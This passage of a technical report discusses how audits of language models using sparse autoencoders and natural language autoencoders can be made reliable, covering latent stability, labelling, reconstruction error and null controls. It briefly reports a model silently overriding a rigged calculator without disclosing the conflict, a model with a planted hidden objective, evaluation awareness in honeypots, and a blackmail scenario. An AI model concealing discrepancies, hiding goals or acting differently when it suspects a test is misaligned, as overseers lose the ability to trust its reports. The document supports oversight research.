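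The strongest check used training data rather than activations. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in a Russian answer, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the prompt reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian after the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions named the eventual language well before the model used it and hardly ever named another foreign language, which is discriminant evidence. The team suspected faulty training examples and searched for them. The search could have found nothing, but it found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

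A second case relied on a method closer to the NLA. The team gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. Attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE latents affect an output, supported this. A latent for "ends in 91" was active before the tool call and outweighed the tool's result. The NLA descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the answer, so the team concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. The attribution graphs don't settle whether that conclusion is correct.

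For evaluation awareness the team had no training record to search, so it varied how much each situation resembled a test. It took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model found awareness in any of them. The measure moved in the expected direction in three comparisons:

- It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.
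- On six evaluations, steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measure and steering away from it lowered it.
- On eleven evaluations, making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering comparison is the weakest of the three. Steering alters the activations that the NLA reads, so the comparison may show only that the NLA can detect the added vector. Rewriting the prompts doesn't edit the activations directly, but realistic prompts also contain fewer exam-like phrases, so an NLA that only described the format would also report less awareness. The comparison with real use is stronger because it included traffic flagged for harmful content, which resembles a safety test without being one, and the measure was low there too.

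Because a transcript counts if any one of 50 tokens is flagged, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per token would flag about 5% of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They also warn that the NLA might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic produced all of these results on a model that outsiders can't inspect in the same way.

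Reported agreement between NLA descriptions and SAE latents is also generally strong. Part of this agreement could come from similar wording. The NLA learned its initial style from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which the NLA team says introduced unknown biases, and a language model labelled most of the latents in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit. If language models tend to call the same pattern "evaluation awareness", the two methods can agree on that label even when it is wrong.

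### The label is a measurement too

The usual automated way to label a latent has two stages. One language model reads texts that activate the latent and writes an explanation, and another uses the explanation to predict where the latent fires. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests what the score depends on by changing one part of the procedure at a time, aiming for about 250 active latents in each experiment. It uses SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model.

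They compared four scores. Simulation asks the second model to predict how strongly the latent fires, detection asks which texts activate it, and fuzzing asks whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Purity measures whether the texts with the strongest activations express the concept. For each score, the team calculated the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

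the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means that a latent keeps its score whatever changes, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. The results for Pythia-160M were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts (4 collections) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
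| Random draw of example texts (5 draws) | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the explanation (2 models) | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation (3 paraphrases) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

On Pythia-160M, the source and the draw together accounted for 59% to 88% of the variance in the four scores, while the choice among three SAE architectures accounted for at most 2%. On Apertus-8B, architecture accounted for 15% of the variance in the detection score and at most 3% in the others. The percentages in the main text differ somewhat from this detailed breakdown, but in both, architecture has a much smaller effect than the other choices combined.

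The explanations changed much less than the scores. For one latent, five draws gave almost identical explanations, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. For every score except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring latents from two different draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance. A developer who picks latents by score may therefore be picking largely at random.

Some of the instability may be specific to this set-up. The average simulation score over all the latents ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws. Independent noise on some 240 latents would produce far less variation, so something about each draw probably affected all of them. A low ICC across text sources can also be legitimate, since a latent for programming code would rarely activate on Wikipedia text. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text. The study used only one scoring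 model and one layer per model. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with new draws and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning.

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) assesses latents without using explanations of them. In its main test, intruder detection, a judge sees four texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and must pick out the one that doesn't. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. On 105 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, human judges (the authors themselves) averaged 64%. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores.

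They also found that, among the explanation-based methods, fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with their human scores, while detection scores had only 0.48. In the other study, detection was the most stable of the four scores and fuzzing was the least reliable overall. The two teams used different SAEs and prompts, so the results may not conflict, but they are a reason not to choose a score for its stability alone. In ISO's terms, detection may have better precision than fuzzing but worse trueness.

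Intruder detection shows whether a latent's activating texts have something in common, but not whether a label names it correctly. A latent that fires on every contrived prompt would score well even if it were labelled "recognises a test". An auditor could fix this by choosing intruders that are near misses, such as contrived stories that aren't tests. The texts should also include weak activations. Given four texts from the strongest tenth of a latent's activations and one from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. If a latent's weak and strong activations look that different, a label based only on the strongest may not apply to the rest.

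A standard should therefore require a second, independent labelling of every latent or group of latents that a finding uses. The second labeller could be a person or another developer's language model, and shouldn't know the first label or what the audit is looking for. They would label from a new sample of texts, including near misses and texts that activate the latent only weakly. The developer would then use each label to predict the latent's activity on texts that neither labeller had seen, and report both results. This test is needed even when the two labels have similar wording, because both labellers can miss the same distinction.

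An intruder accuracy of 64% over 20 trials has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, and 100 trials reduce this to about 9. Running that many trials for each latent would be a lot of work for a whole dictionary but is manageable for the few latents that an audit report relies on.

### When methods disagree

Two methods can measure the same thing and still disagree because their results are noisy. If their reliabilities (each method's correlation with its own repeated results) are $r_A$ and $r_B$, and their random errors are independent, the expected correlation between them can't exceed $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, that limit is about 0.67. The developer should therefore report how well each method agrees with itself before anyone interprets a low correlation between them.

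A method may also be unable to detect the concept. Before counting a null result as evidence, the developer should test the method on cases where the concept is plainly present. In Anthropic's tests on a model with a planted hidden objective, SAEs found latents for individual symptoms but missed the idea that connected them. An NLA found that idea at one layer, but NLAs at a later layer did not.

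Developers can usually think of an explanation for a disagreement, but the explanation needs its own test. In a scenario where Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure detected less evaluation awareness than the model expressed openly in its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in an answer of several thousand. But when they checked tokens right next to such remarks, the NLA descriptions showed no awareness there either, so sampling can't be the whole explanation. The team leaves the matter open.

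A standard could treat an unexplained disagreement in the same way. The developer would report the finding as unresolved, or narrow it to the part that both methods support. In the arithmetic case, that would be the claim that the model computed 491 in advance. A majority vote would be a poor substitute, because three methods that share an error would outvote one that doesn't. A credible positive result from any method should block an absence claim until the developer explains the result.

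The developer also has to list every method it tried, including those that didn't support the finding. If five independent methods each have a 20% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one of them supports a false finding is 67%.

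## Reporting reconstruction error

An SAE can leave out something the model uses even when a latent reappears in every retraining and two labellers agree on its name. A standard should therefore require the developer to report how large the omitted part of the activation is and whether the audited behaviour depends on it.

### Three measures

The most common measure is explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

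where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the average.

The rise in next-token loss measures how much worse the model predicts text when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), an ordinary SAE trained on GPT-2 raised the loss by 0.145, from 3.139. Since $e^{-0.145}$ is about 0.865, the model typically gave the correct token about 13% less probability.

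The third measure is the change in the audited behaviour under the same replacement. If the audit concerns how often a model says it is being tested, the developer counts those remarks with $x$ and again with $\hat{x}$.

### Why the measures disagree

Explained variance weights each direction by its variance, but later layers may respond strongly to a direction with little variance. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs "end to end", to match the model's output instead of its activations. One of these had almost the same effect on the loss as the ordinary SAE, with 27.5 active latents per token instead of 69.4. However, it reproduced the activations at later layers much less accurately, which suggests that the model reached similar outputs through different computations. Its latents also varied more between seeds. An SAE can therefore raise the loss only slightly even if its latents describe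 a computation the original model doesn't perform.

The rise in loss at a given explained variance also depends on where in the network the SAE is trained. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. Explained variance was roughly the same at each location within a layer, but the rise in loss was consistently larger for the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, than for the outputs of the attention and feedforward components. A single threshold for explained variance would therefore allow a larger rise in loss for residual-stream SAEs than for the others.

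In some models, one direction accounts for most of the variance. A few activations are extremely large, and the SAE can score well by reconstructing these and little else. If the dominant direction has a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{1-\mathrm{EV}}{1-w_1} .$$

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of variance was about 2.1 times as high outside the dominant direction as it was overall.

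This makes published scores hard to compare. The same study reports 99.6% for GPT-2, while Gerasimov and colleagues report 89.2% for a nearby layer, both with 64 active latents per token. The widths, training texts and processing of activations differ, but the dominant direction probably explains much of the gap, since the 99.6% figure drops to about 86% without it. Leaving out the first token of each text doesn't reliably solve the problem. It reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A developer should report explained variance both with and without that direction.

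Many evaluations also report "loss recovered", which can make the loss look better than it is. It compares the rise in loss from using the SAE's reconstruction with the rise from removing the activation altogether. If removal raises the loss by 7 and the SAE raises it by 0.14, the score is 0.98, although 0.14 is a noticeable loss of accuracy. The raw rise in loss is more informative. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives scores between 0.98 and 1.00 for dictionaries trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens, whose absorption rates ranged from about 10% to 27%. These dictionaries had roughly 1,000 to 2,000 active latents per token, which makes high scores easier to reach, but the example shows that dictionaries with nearly the same score can still differ substantially.

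### Ordinary text and the audit's prompts

McDougall and colleagues computed their measures on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, drawn from text like Gemma 3's training data. This is a sensible way to compare dictionaries, but a safety audit may use long transcripts of a model working with tools, or contrived stories about blackmail. Suppose such text makes up 0.1% of the sample, and the SAE explains only 40% of the variance in its activations, compared with 89% elsewhere. If activations vary equally on both kinds of text, the average falls by only about 0.05 percentage points.

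Two SAEs that look equally good on ordinary text can differ on a specific task. Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs can have equal error and equal sparsity even though a linear probe can recover different information from their reconstructions. For example, if one entry of the activation marks tests and another marks computer code, an SAE that halves the first can have the same total error as one that halves the second.

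Deshpande then trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2, with one SAE in each pair also trained to preserve what probes can read. The two SAEs in a pair had nearly equal reconstruction error, and the modified one also passed a test of its average effect on the model's output on ordinary text. But it did worse than the unmodified one on a task where the model must work out which of two named people a sentence refers to. An auditor who saw only the averages would have treated the two SAEs as interchangeable.

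Long transcripts are also a problem. Braun and colleagues cite a test by Evan Anders and Joseph Bloom in which SAEs trained on texts of a given length failed on activations from longer ones. A wider dictionary may not help much, because Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that large and small SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly.

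Explained variance can be lower on the audit's prompts than on ordinary text even when the SAE's errors are the same size, because the error is divided by the variance. Suppose the average squared error is 11 on both, but the variance is 100 on ordinary text and only 50 on the prompts, because the prompts resemble one another. Explained variance is then 0.89 on ordinary text and 0.78 on the prompts. The developer should report the error on the prompts divided by each of the two variances.

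### Why an error threshold doesn't protect a finding

An explained variance of 0.89 leaves out 11% of the variance. A direction that carries 1% could be missing entirely, and so could ten others like it. More generally, if $s_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, and $u_i$ is the error along that direction divided by the variance there, then over a full set of perpendicular directions

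$$1-\mathrm{EV} = \sum_i s_i u_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u_i \le \frac{1-\mathrm{EV}}{s_i}.$$

If a direction is lost completely, $u_i = 1$. With an explained variance of 0.89 and a direction that holds 1% of the variance, the formula only guarantees that $u_i$ is at most 11, so the direction could be lost completely. The explained-variance threshold would have to be 0.995 to guarantee that at least half of that direction's variance survives.

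Features that matter in an audit may account for far less than 1% of the variance. Suppose a feature is present on one token in 1,000 of ordinary text and, when present, contributes a squared length equal to a tenth of the total variance on that text. Losing the feature completely would lower explained variance by about 0.0001. If it is present on half the tokens in the audit's prompts, losing it there would lower explained variance by about 0.05, using the same denominator. Measuring on the audit's prompts therefore makes the loss easier to notice, but explained variance still doesn't show which direction is missing.

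The developer can measure that directly if another method supplies a direction $g$ for the concept, such as the average difference between activations on tests and on ordinary requests:

$$u_g = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[(g\cdot e)^2]}{\mathbb{E}\,[(g\cdot(x-\bar{x}))^2]}, \qquad e = x-\hat{x}.$$

A value near 1 or above would mean that the dictionary misses most of what varies along $g$, even if its overall score is good. A low value would mean only that the reconstruction preserves that direction, not that any single latent represents the concept. Korznikov and colleagues found on synthetic data that a dictionary can reconstruct well and still recover the true features poorly.

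### What the error contains

Part of an SAE's reconstruction error can be predicted from the original activation, so auditors can't dismiss it all as random noise. Engels and colleagues fit a linear map to predict the error from the activation on public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. This would be expected if the SAEs had failed to learn some directions, because when an SAE misses a direction $g$ of unit length, its error contains $(g\cdot x)\,g$, which is a linear function of the activation $x$.

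The linear part shrank as the dictionaries became wider, which fits the idea that it contains features they had not yet learned. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when L0 was fixed, so width alone may never remove it. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more careful search reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part. A language model's explanations also predicted the linear SAE's latents about 5 percentage points better, so the nonlinear part may be harder to interpret. Both parts affected the studied model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

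To test a claim that a concept is absent, a developer could use the same technique to search for the concept in the original dictionary's reconstruction error. Finding a relevant latent there would refute the claim, but finding none would be weak evidence for it, since the second SAE doesn't capture more than half of the error.

Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs include reconstruction error in the calculation. They replace components of the model with sparse dictionaries and add an error node wherever the replacement differs from the original on the prompt being studied. With these nodes, the graph accounts for the model's output on that prompt however poor the dictionaries are. But error nodes have no labels, and the graph can't trace their causes. If latents contribute 3 units to an output and error nodes contribute 2, 40% of the contribution is unexplained.

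A developer who cites such a graph should report that share for the prompts in the audit. The share may not be small, as Braun and colleagues cite earlier work by Samuel Marks and others in which a significant part of some latents' effect on performance passed through the reconstruction error. The developer should also report how faithfully the replacement model matches the original without error nodes, such as how often the two choose the same next token.

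### The conflict with stability

A demand for low error can conflict with a demand for latents that reappear across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues measured both on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in every dictionary:

| SAE design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| Hierarchical TopK (one dictionary for several sparsity levels) | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
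| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

A standard that required an explained variance of at least 0.89 would in effect prescribe a training method, because it would reject both ReLU dictionaries and accept TopK with 64 active latents, where nearly one latent in ten almost never reappears. A standard that allowed at most 1% unstable latents would also in effect prescribe one, since it would accept both ReLU dictionaries and reject that TopK dictionary.

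A rule based only on stability would also favor a low L0. Among the TopK dictionaries, the one with 32 active latents has the fewest unstable latents, but when L0 is too low, latents mix correlated features. A rule based only on explained variance would favor activating more latents, which makes the dictionary harder to read.

The conflict is more severe for some designs than for others. JumpReLU with an L0 of 93 and TopK with an L0 of 80 both reach 0.902, but JumpReLU has a third as many unstable latents. Some of the ReLU design's shortfall may also be less serious than it looks, because the $L_1$ penalty shrinks activations. A reconstruction that captured every direction at 90% of its proper strength would leave 1% of the variance unexplained without losing any direction. The developer could rescale the reconstruction to minimize the error and report the score before and after.

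Small changes to training can improve stability with little effect on reconstruction error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that adding a penalty on activation size to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the share of matched latents from 6.4% to 94.9% among the 50 whose ablation did the most damage. Sparsity and error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. Starting one latent along the dominant direction raised the share only to 68% and increased that error from 0.149 to 0.165. These results cover only 50 latents per dictionary, so they don't show that a whole dictionary can be made stable without increasing error. They do suggest that any fixed estimate of how much error must rise for a given gain in stability would soon be out of date.

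The evidence favours requiring developers to report reconstruction error over setting a minimum score. For each dictionary behind a finding, the developer would report the explained variance, the rise in next-token loss and the change in the model's behaviour, all measured on the audit's prompts. The developer would also report the reappearance count for the latents used.

### Removing only the error

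The most direct test of whether the error matters is to remove it and leave everything else in place. Since $x = \hat{x} + e$, this means passing $\hat{x}$ to the later layers. Combining this with an ablation of the finding's latent, whose contribution is $h_j d_j$, gives four conditions. The rates below are invented:

| Condition | Activation passed on | Answers that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
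| Original model | $\hat{x} + e$ | 80% |
| Error removed | $\hat{x}$ | 78% |
| Latent ablated, error kept | $\hat{x} - h_j d_j + e$ | 70% |
| Latent ablated, error removed | $\hat{x} - h_j d_j$ | 20% |

In this example, the latents are enough to produce the behaviour, because removing the error hardly changes it. The usual ablation, which keeps the error, suggests that the latent matters little, but ablating the latent with the error removed eliminates most of the behaviour. The error probably contained the same information as the latent and compensated for its absence. If removing the error alone had reduced the rate to 20%, the developer could not claim that the dictionary accounts for the behaviour.

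A drop can also mean that the replacement damaged the model in general, so the developer should check the next-token loss on the same prompts and repeat the test with a different disturbance of the same size. A vector pointing from one real activation towards another is a fairer control than a random vector. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors harm predictions more than random vectors of equal length do, but later studies found no such difference when they used the fairer control.

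If the behaviour survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, the label may still be wrong, and the model may have reached the same answer through different computations, as with Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs. Comparing activations at later layers with and without the replacement would help to detect the second problem.

The behaviour also has to be common enough to measure. If a model misbehaves on none of 100 prompts either before or after the replacement, the true rate in each condition could still be as high as 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in over 80% of its honeypots. Such remarks would give a more sensitive measure, since a fall from 80 to 60 in 100 answers would be well beyond sampling noise.

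## Comparison with baselines and null controls

A finding may be worth little even if the latent it is built on reappears under every seed and keeps its label. A baseline comparison tests whether a simpler method could have supported the same claim with fewer errors, and a null control tests whether the analysis would produce an apparent finding regardless of what the model has learned.

### Probes, prompts and simple directions

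*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites three comparisons from 2025 in which SAEs did worse than baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents, and plain logistic regression did better when examples were scarce, when labels contained errors and when the test texts differed from the training texts. Wu and colleagues built a steering benchmark, AxBench, and found that SAE steering was worse than prompting and difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs also did worse on a safety-relevant classification task, and announced in their report's title that the team was "deprioritising SAE research".

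The conditions in the first comparison make the result more damaging. An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so they can't contain information that the vector lacks. They could still make the vector's information easier for a classifier to learn from a few imperfect examples. One would therefore expect SAEs to have an advantage when data is scarce, labels are wrong or texts are unfamiliar, but they did worse than the baselines under those conditions.

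The 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues used are now part of SAEBench. Chanin measured an average accuracy of 76% for classifiers that used one latent, 78% for two and 80% for five, on a public Gemma-2-2B dictionary with about 65,000 latents. So even a latent selected as the best single detector of a known concept will often be wrong.

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 already included a baseline of this kind for causal claims, the four steering directions computed without an SAE. These had similar effects, so the claim that such directions affect the behaviour doesn't depend on an SAE.

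### Concepts nobody thought to look for

A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already have the concept in mind. Defenders of SAEs usually argue that SAEs are meant to discover unknown concepts, so comparing them with probes on known concepts measures the wrong ability.

Anthropic's audits give this defence some support, because the "fake or suspicious content" latent came from a ranking, without anyone supplying examples of that concept. The support is limited, since Anthropic was already looking for evaluation awareness and chose what to follow up. In Anthropic's tests on a model with a planted objective, a natural language autoencoder found the central idea that SAEs had missed. The fair baseline for discovery is therefore another discovery method, applied to the same model with the same effort.

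The defence also stops applying once the latent has a label, because the concept is then known. The auditor can collect examples of it from another source, train a probe and compute a difference-in-means direction. If these work, the SAE was useful for suggesting the concept, but the simpler methods can provide the evidence. If the latent classifies new examples correctly and the probe doesn't, the developer has a good argument for using the SAE.

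### Running the analysis on an untrained model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of each. One version had the weights from before training. Another had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A third kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) and randomized everything else.

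A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE and then used each label to judge which marked tokens had activated the latent. In many settings the labels scored about as well for the randomized models as for the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The scores fell almost to chance in a further control, where every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding so that no token had a consistent representation. The scoring method can therefore detect when there is no structure at all, but it often can't distinguish a trained model from a randomized one.

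One likely reason is that an untrained model still receives real text. Suppose the embeddings have the form $x = Dz$, where $z$ is sparse and records which properties a token has. A random linear layer $W$ then produces

$$Wx = (WD)\,z .$$

The sparse coefficients stay the same when the directions change, so an SAE can still recover those coefficients. Real models also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can preserve sparse structure or even add to it, but they don't establish which of these explains their main result.

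In a fully randomized Pythia-6.9B, a latent at layer 20 fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model described it as nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something. An auditor who relied on that label could wrongly claim that the model represents authority.

Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

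$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\ln \pi(v),$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token $v$. A latent that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In trained models the average entropy rose in later layers, while in randomized ones it tended to stay low. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. This is a rough measure of abstraction, but an auditor can compute it for any latent. A latent for "recognises a test" that fires almost entirely on the word "test" would be weak evidence of evaluation awareness.

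Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2. They call this a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-imaging study that appeared to find activity in a dead fish. In the trained GPT-2, a large share of latents were stable over a wide range of cosine thresholds. In the random model, that share collapsed and left mostly unstable latents, although automatic labels could still score highly. Replication across seeds can therefore expose a failure that label scores don't reveal. The experiment used one small architecture, so it doesn't show that latents from every untrained model will be unstable.

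For an audit, the developer would train an SAE on an untrained copy of the model and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for latents and the labelling. If the untrained copy yields a latent that separates the audit's prompts equally well, the developer has shown only that the prompts contain a recognisable pattern. The analysis would then provide no evidence for the original claim, although the claim could still be true, because a trained model may represent something that is also visible in the words.

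An untrained model can't serve as the control for a causal claim, because it has no behaviour to change. The developer can instead steer with random latents, as Anthropic did with ten. If the chosen latent is no different from the ten random ones, it still has a 1/11 chance (about 9%) of having the largest effect. Using 19 random latents reduces this chance to 5%, and using 99 reduces it to 1%. This assumes that the developer chose the latent before seeing any steering results. If the developer steered with 50 latents and reported the strongest, each control should also be the strongest of 50 random latents.

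### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used three baselines that keep the trained model but randomize part of the SAE. In the frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder is trained. In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder weights stay random while the thresholds and decoder directions are trained. In the soft-frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder directions are trained, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

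In their headline figures, the best frozen version scores close to the fully trained SAE: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test replaces latent values for one entity with those of another, such as Paris with Tokyo. It checks whether the model changes the targeted fact, such as the country, and leaves other facts alone, such as the language. The score is the average of the two results.

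The following averages over three seeds are for a TopK variant on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

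No single frozen dictionary matches the trained one on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing with one latent but falls far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does well on editing but worse on probing. In 30 comparisons across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing with one latent in 21 and on editing in 20.

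The frozen dictionaries still show that a good score can mean little. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test, so the frozen decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Without a control, a developer could easily present a probing score of 0.69 as evidence that the dictionary had learned meaningful directions.

In the editing tests, trained and frozen dictionaries all scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 on the targeted fact and close to 1 on the others, for an average of about 0.5. The similar scores on those layers may therefore mean only that no dictionary's edits worked well.

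A defender can also object that the soft-frozen decoder isn't random because it can still learn a good deal, but this learning explains at most part of the result. Suppose a direction starts at $w_0$, perpendicular to a model feature $f$, with both of length 1. The constraint allows it to move to $0.8\,w_0 + 0.6f$, which has a cosine of 0.6 with $f$, far more than chance would give. Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine with the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the highest possible cosine with $f$ in this example to 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637.

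Replication across seeds would probably catch such a dictionary. If two runs start from perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ and both move as far as allowed towards the same $f$, they end at $0.8a+0.6f$ and $0.8b+0.6f$. The cosine between these is 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. This is a calculation rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a frozen-component control and a seed test detect different faults. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

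Chanin used two other controls on a public Gemma-2-2B dictionary with about 16,000 latents. He first shuffled the directions, so that each latent kept its firing pattern but received another latent's direction. The score for probing with five latents barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the label score stayed at 0.790, but the editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Probing and label scores depend only on when latents fire, so neither can support a claim about what a latent's direction does.

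In the second control, he randomized the weights and set the threshold to keep the L0 about the same. All six scores he tested fell, which counters the suggestion that a completely random SAE would do just as well. But the probing score was still 0.744. The trained dictionary scored 0.858, which is 0.358 above guessing but only 0.114 above the random dictionary, about a third as much.

### The smallest difference that counts

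All these comparisons involve noise. To measure it, Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds. Nothing about the SAE changed, so the spread came entirely from the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs, each tested once, is

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s .$$

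The factor $\sqrt2$ appears because both scores vary. The multiplier $t_{0.025,4}$ is 2.78 instead of the familiar 1.96, because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. For the 65,000-latent dictionary, he reports these values:

| Score | Average | $s$ | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Probing, five latents, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
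| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

On probing with one latent, Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE scored 0.721 and their frozen-decoder baseline scored 0.692. The gap of 0.029 is below the threshold of 0.035, so it would not show that the trained SAE is better if each score came from a single run.

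The two papers used different SAEs, though, and the threshold depends on the SAE. Both SAEs were for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and had similar widths, but Chanin's was a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope. On the 16,000-latent SAE, $s$ was only 0.004, so the threshold would be about 0.016 and a gap of 0.029 would exceed it.

Korznikov and colleagues also averaged three runs, which should reduce the noise. For $S$ runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula becomes

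$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S} .$$

With three runs this is about $2.27\,s$, or 0.020 for $s = 0.009$. (Chanin's text gives a multiplier of roughly 1.6, which is lower than his formula yields.) By this standard the gap would count. But the formula covers only the noise from repeating the test. The three trained scores had a standard deviation of 0.026 and the three frozen ones 0.014, so those runs varied more than Chanin's did. Using these larger spreads, the standard error of the gap is

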